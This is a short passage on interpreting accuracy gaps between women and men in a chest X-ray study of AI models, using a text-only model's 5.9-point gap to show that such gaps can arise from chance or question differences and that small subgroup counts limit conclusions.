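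A gap between groups doesn't prove that a model treats them differently. In the chest X-ray study, DeepSeek-R1-7B had the largest difference in accuracy between women and men, 5.9 points, even though it received no X-rays. The gap may have come from chance or from differences in the questions asked about each group. Comparing the groups on the same type of question reduces the effect of those differences but leaves fewer cases in each comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues report rates based on fewer than ten cases but don't interpret them.
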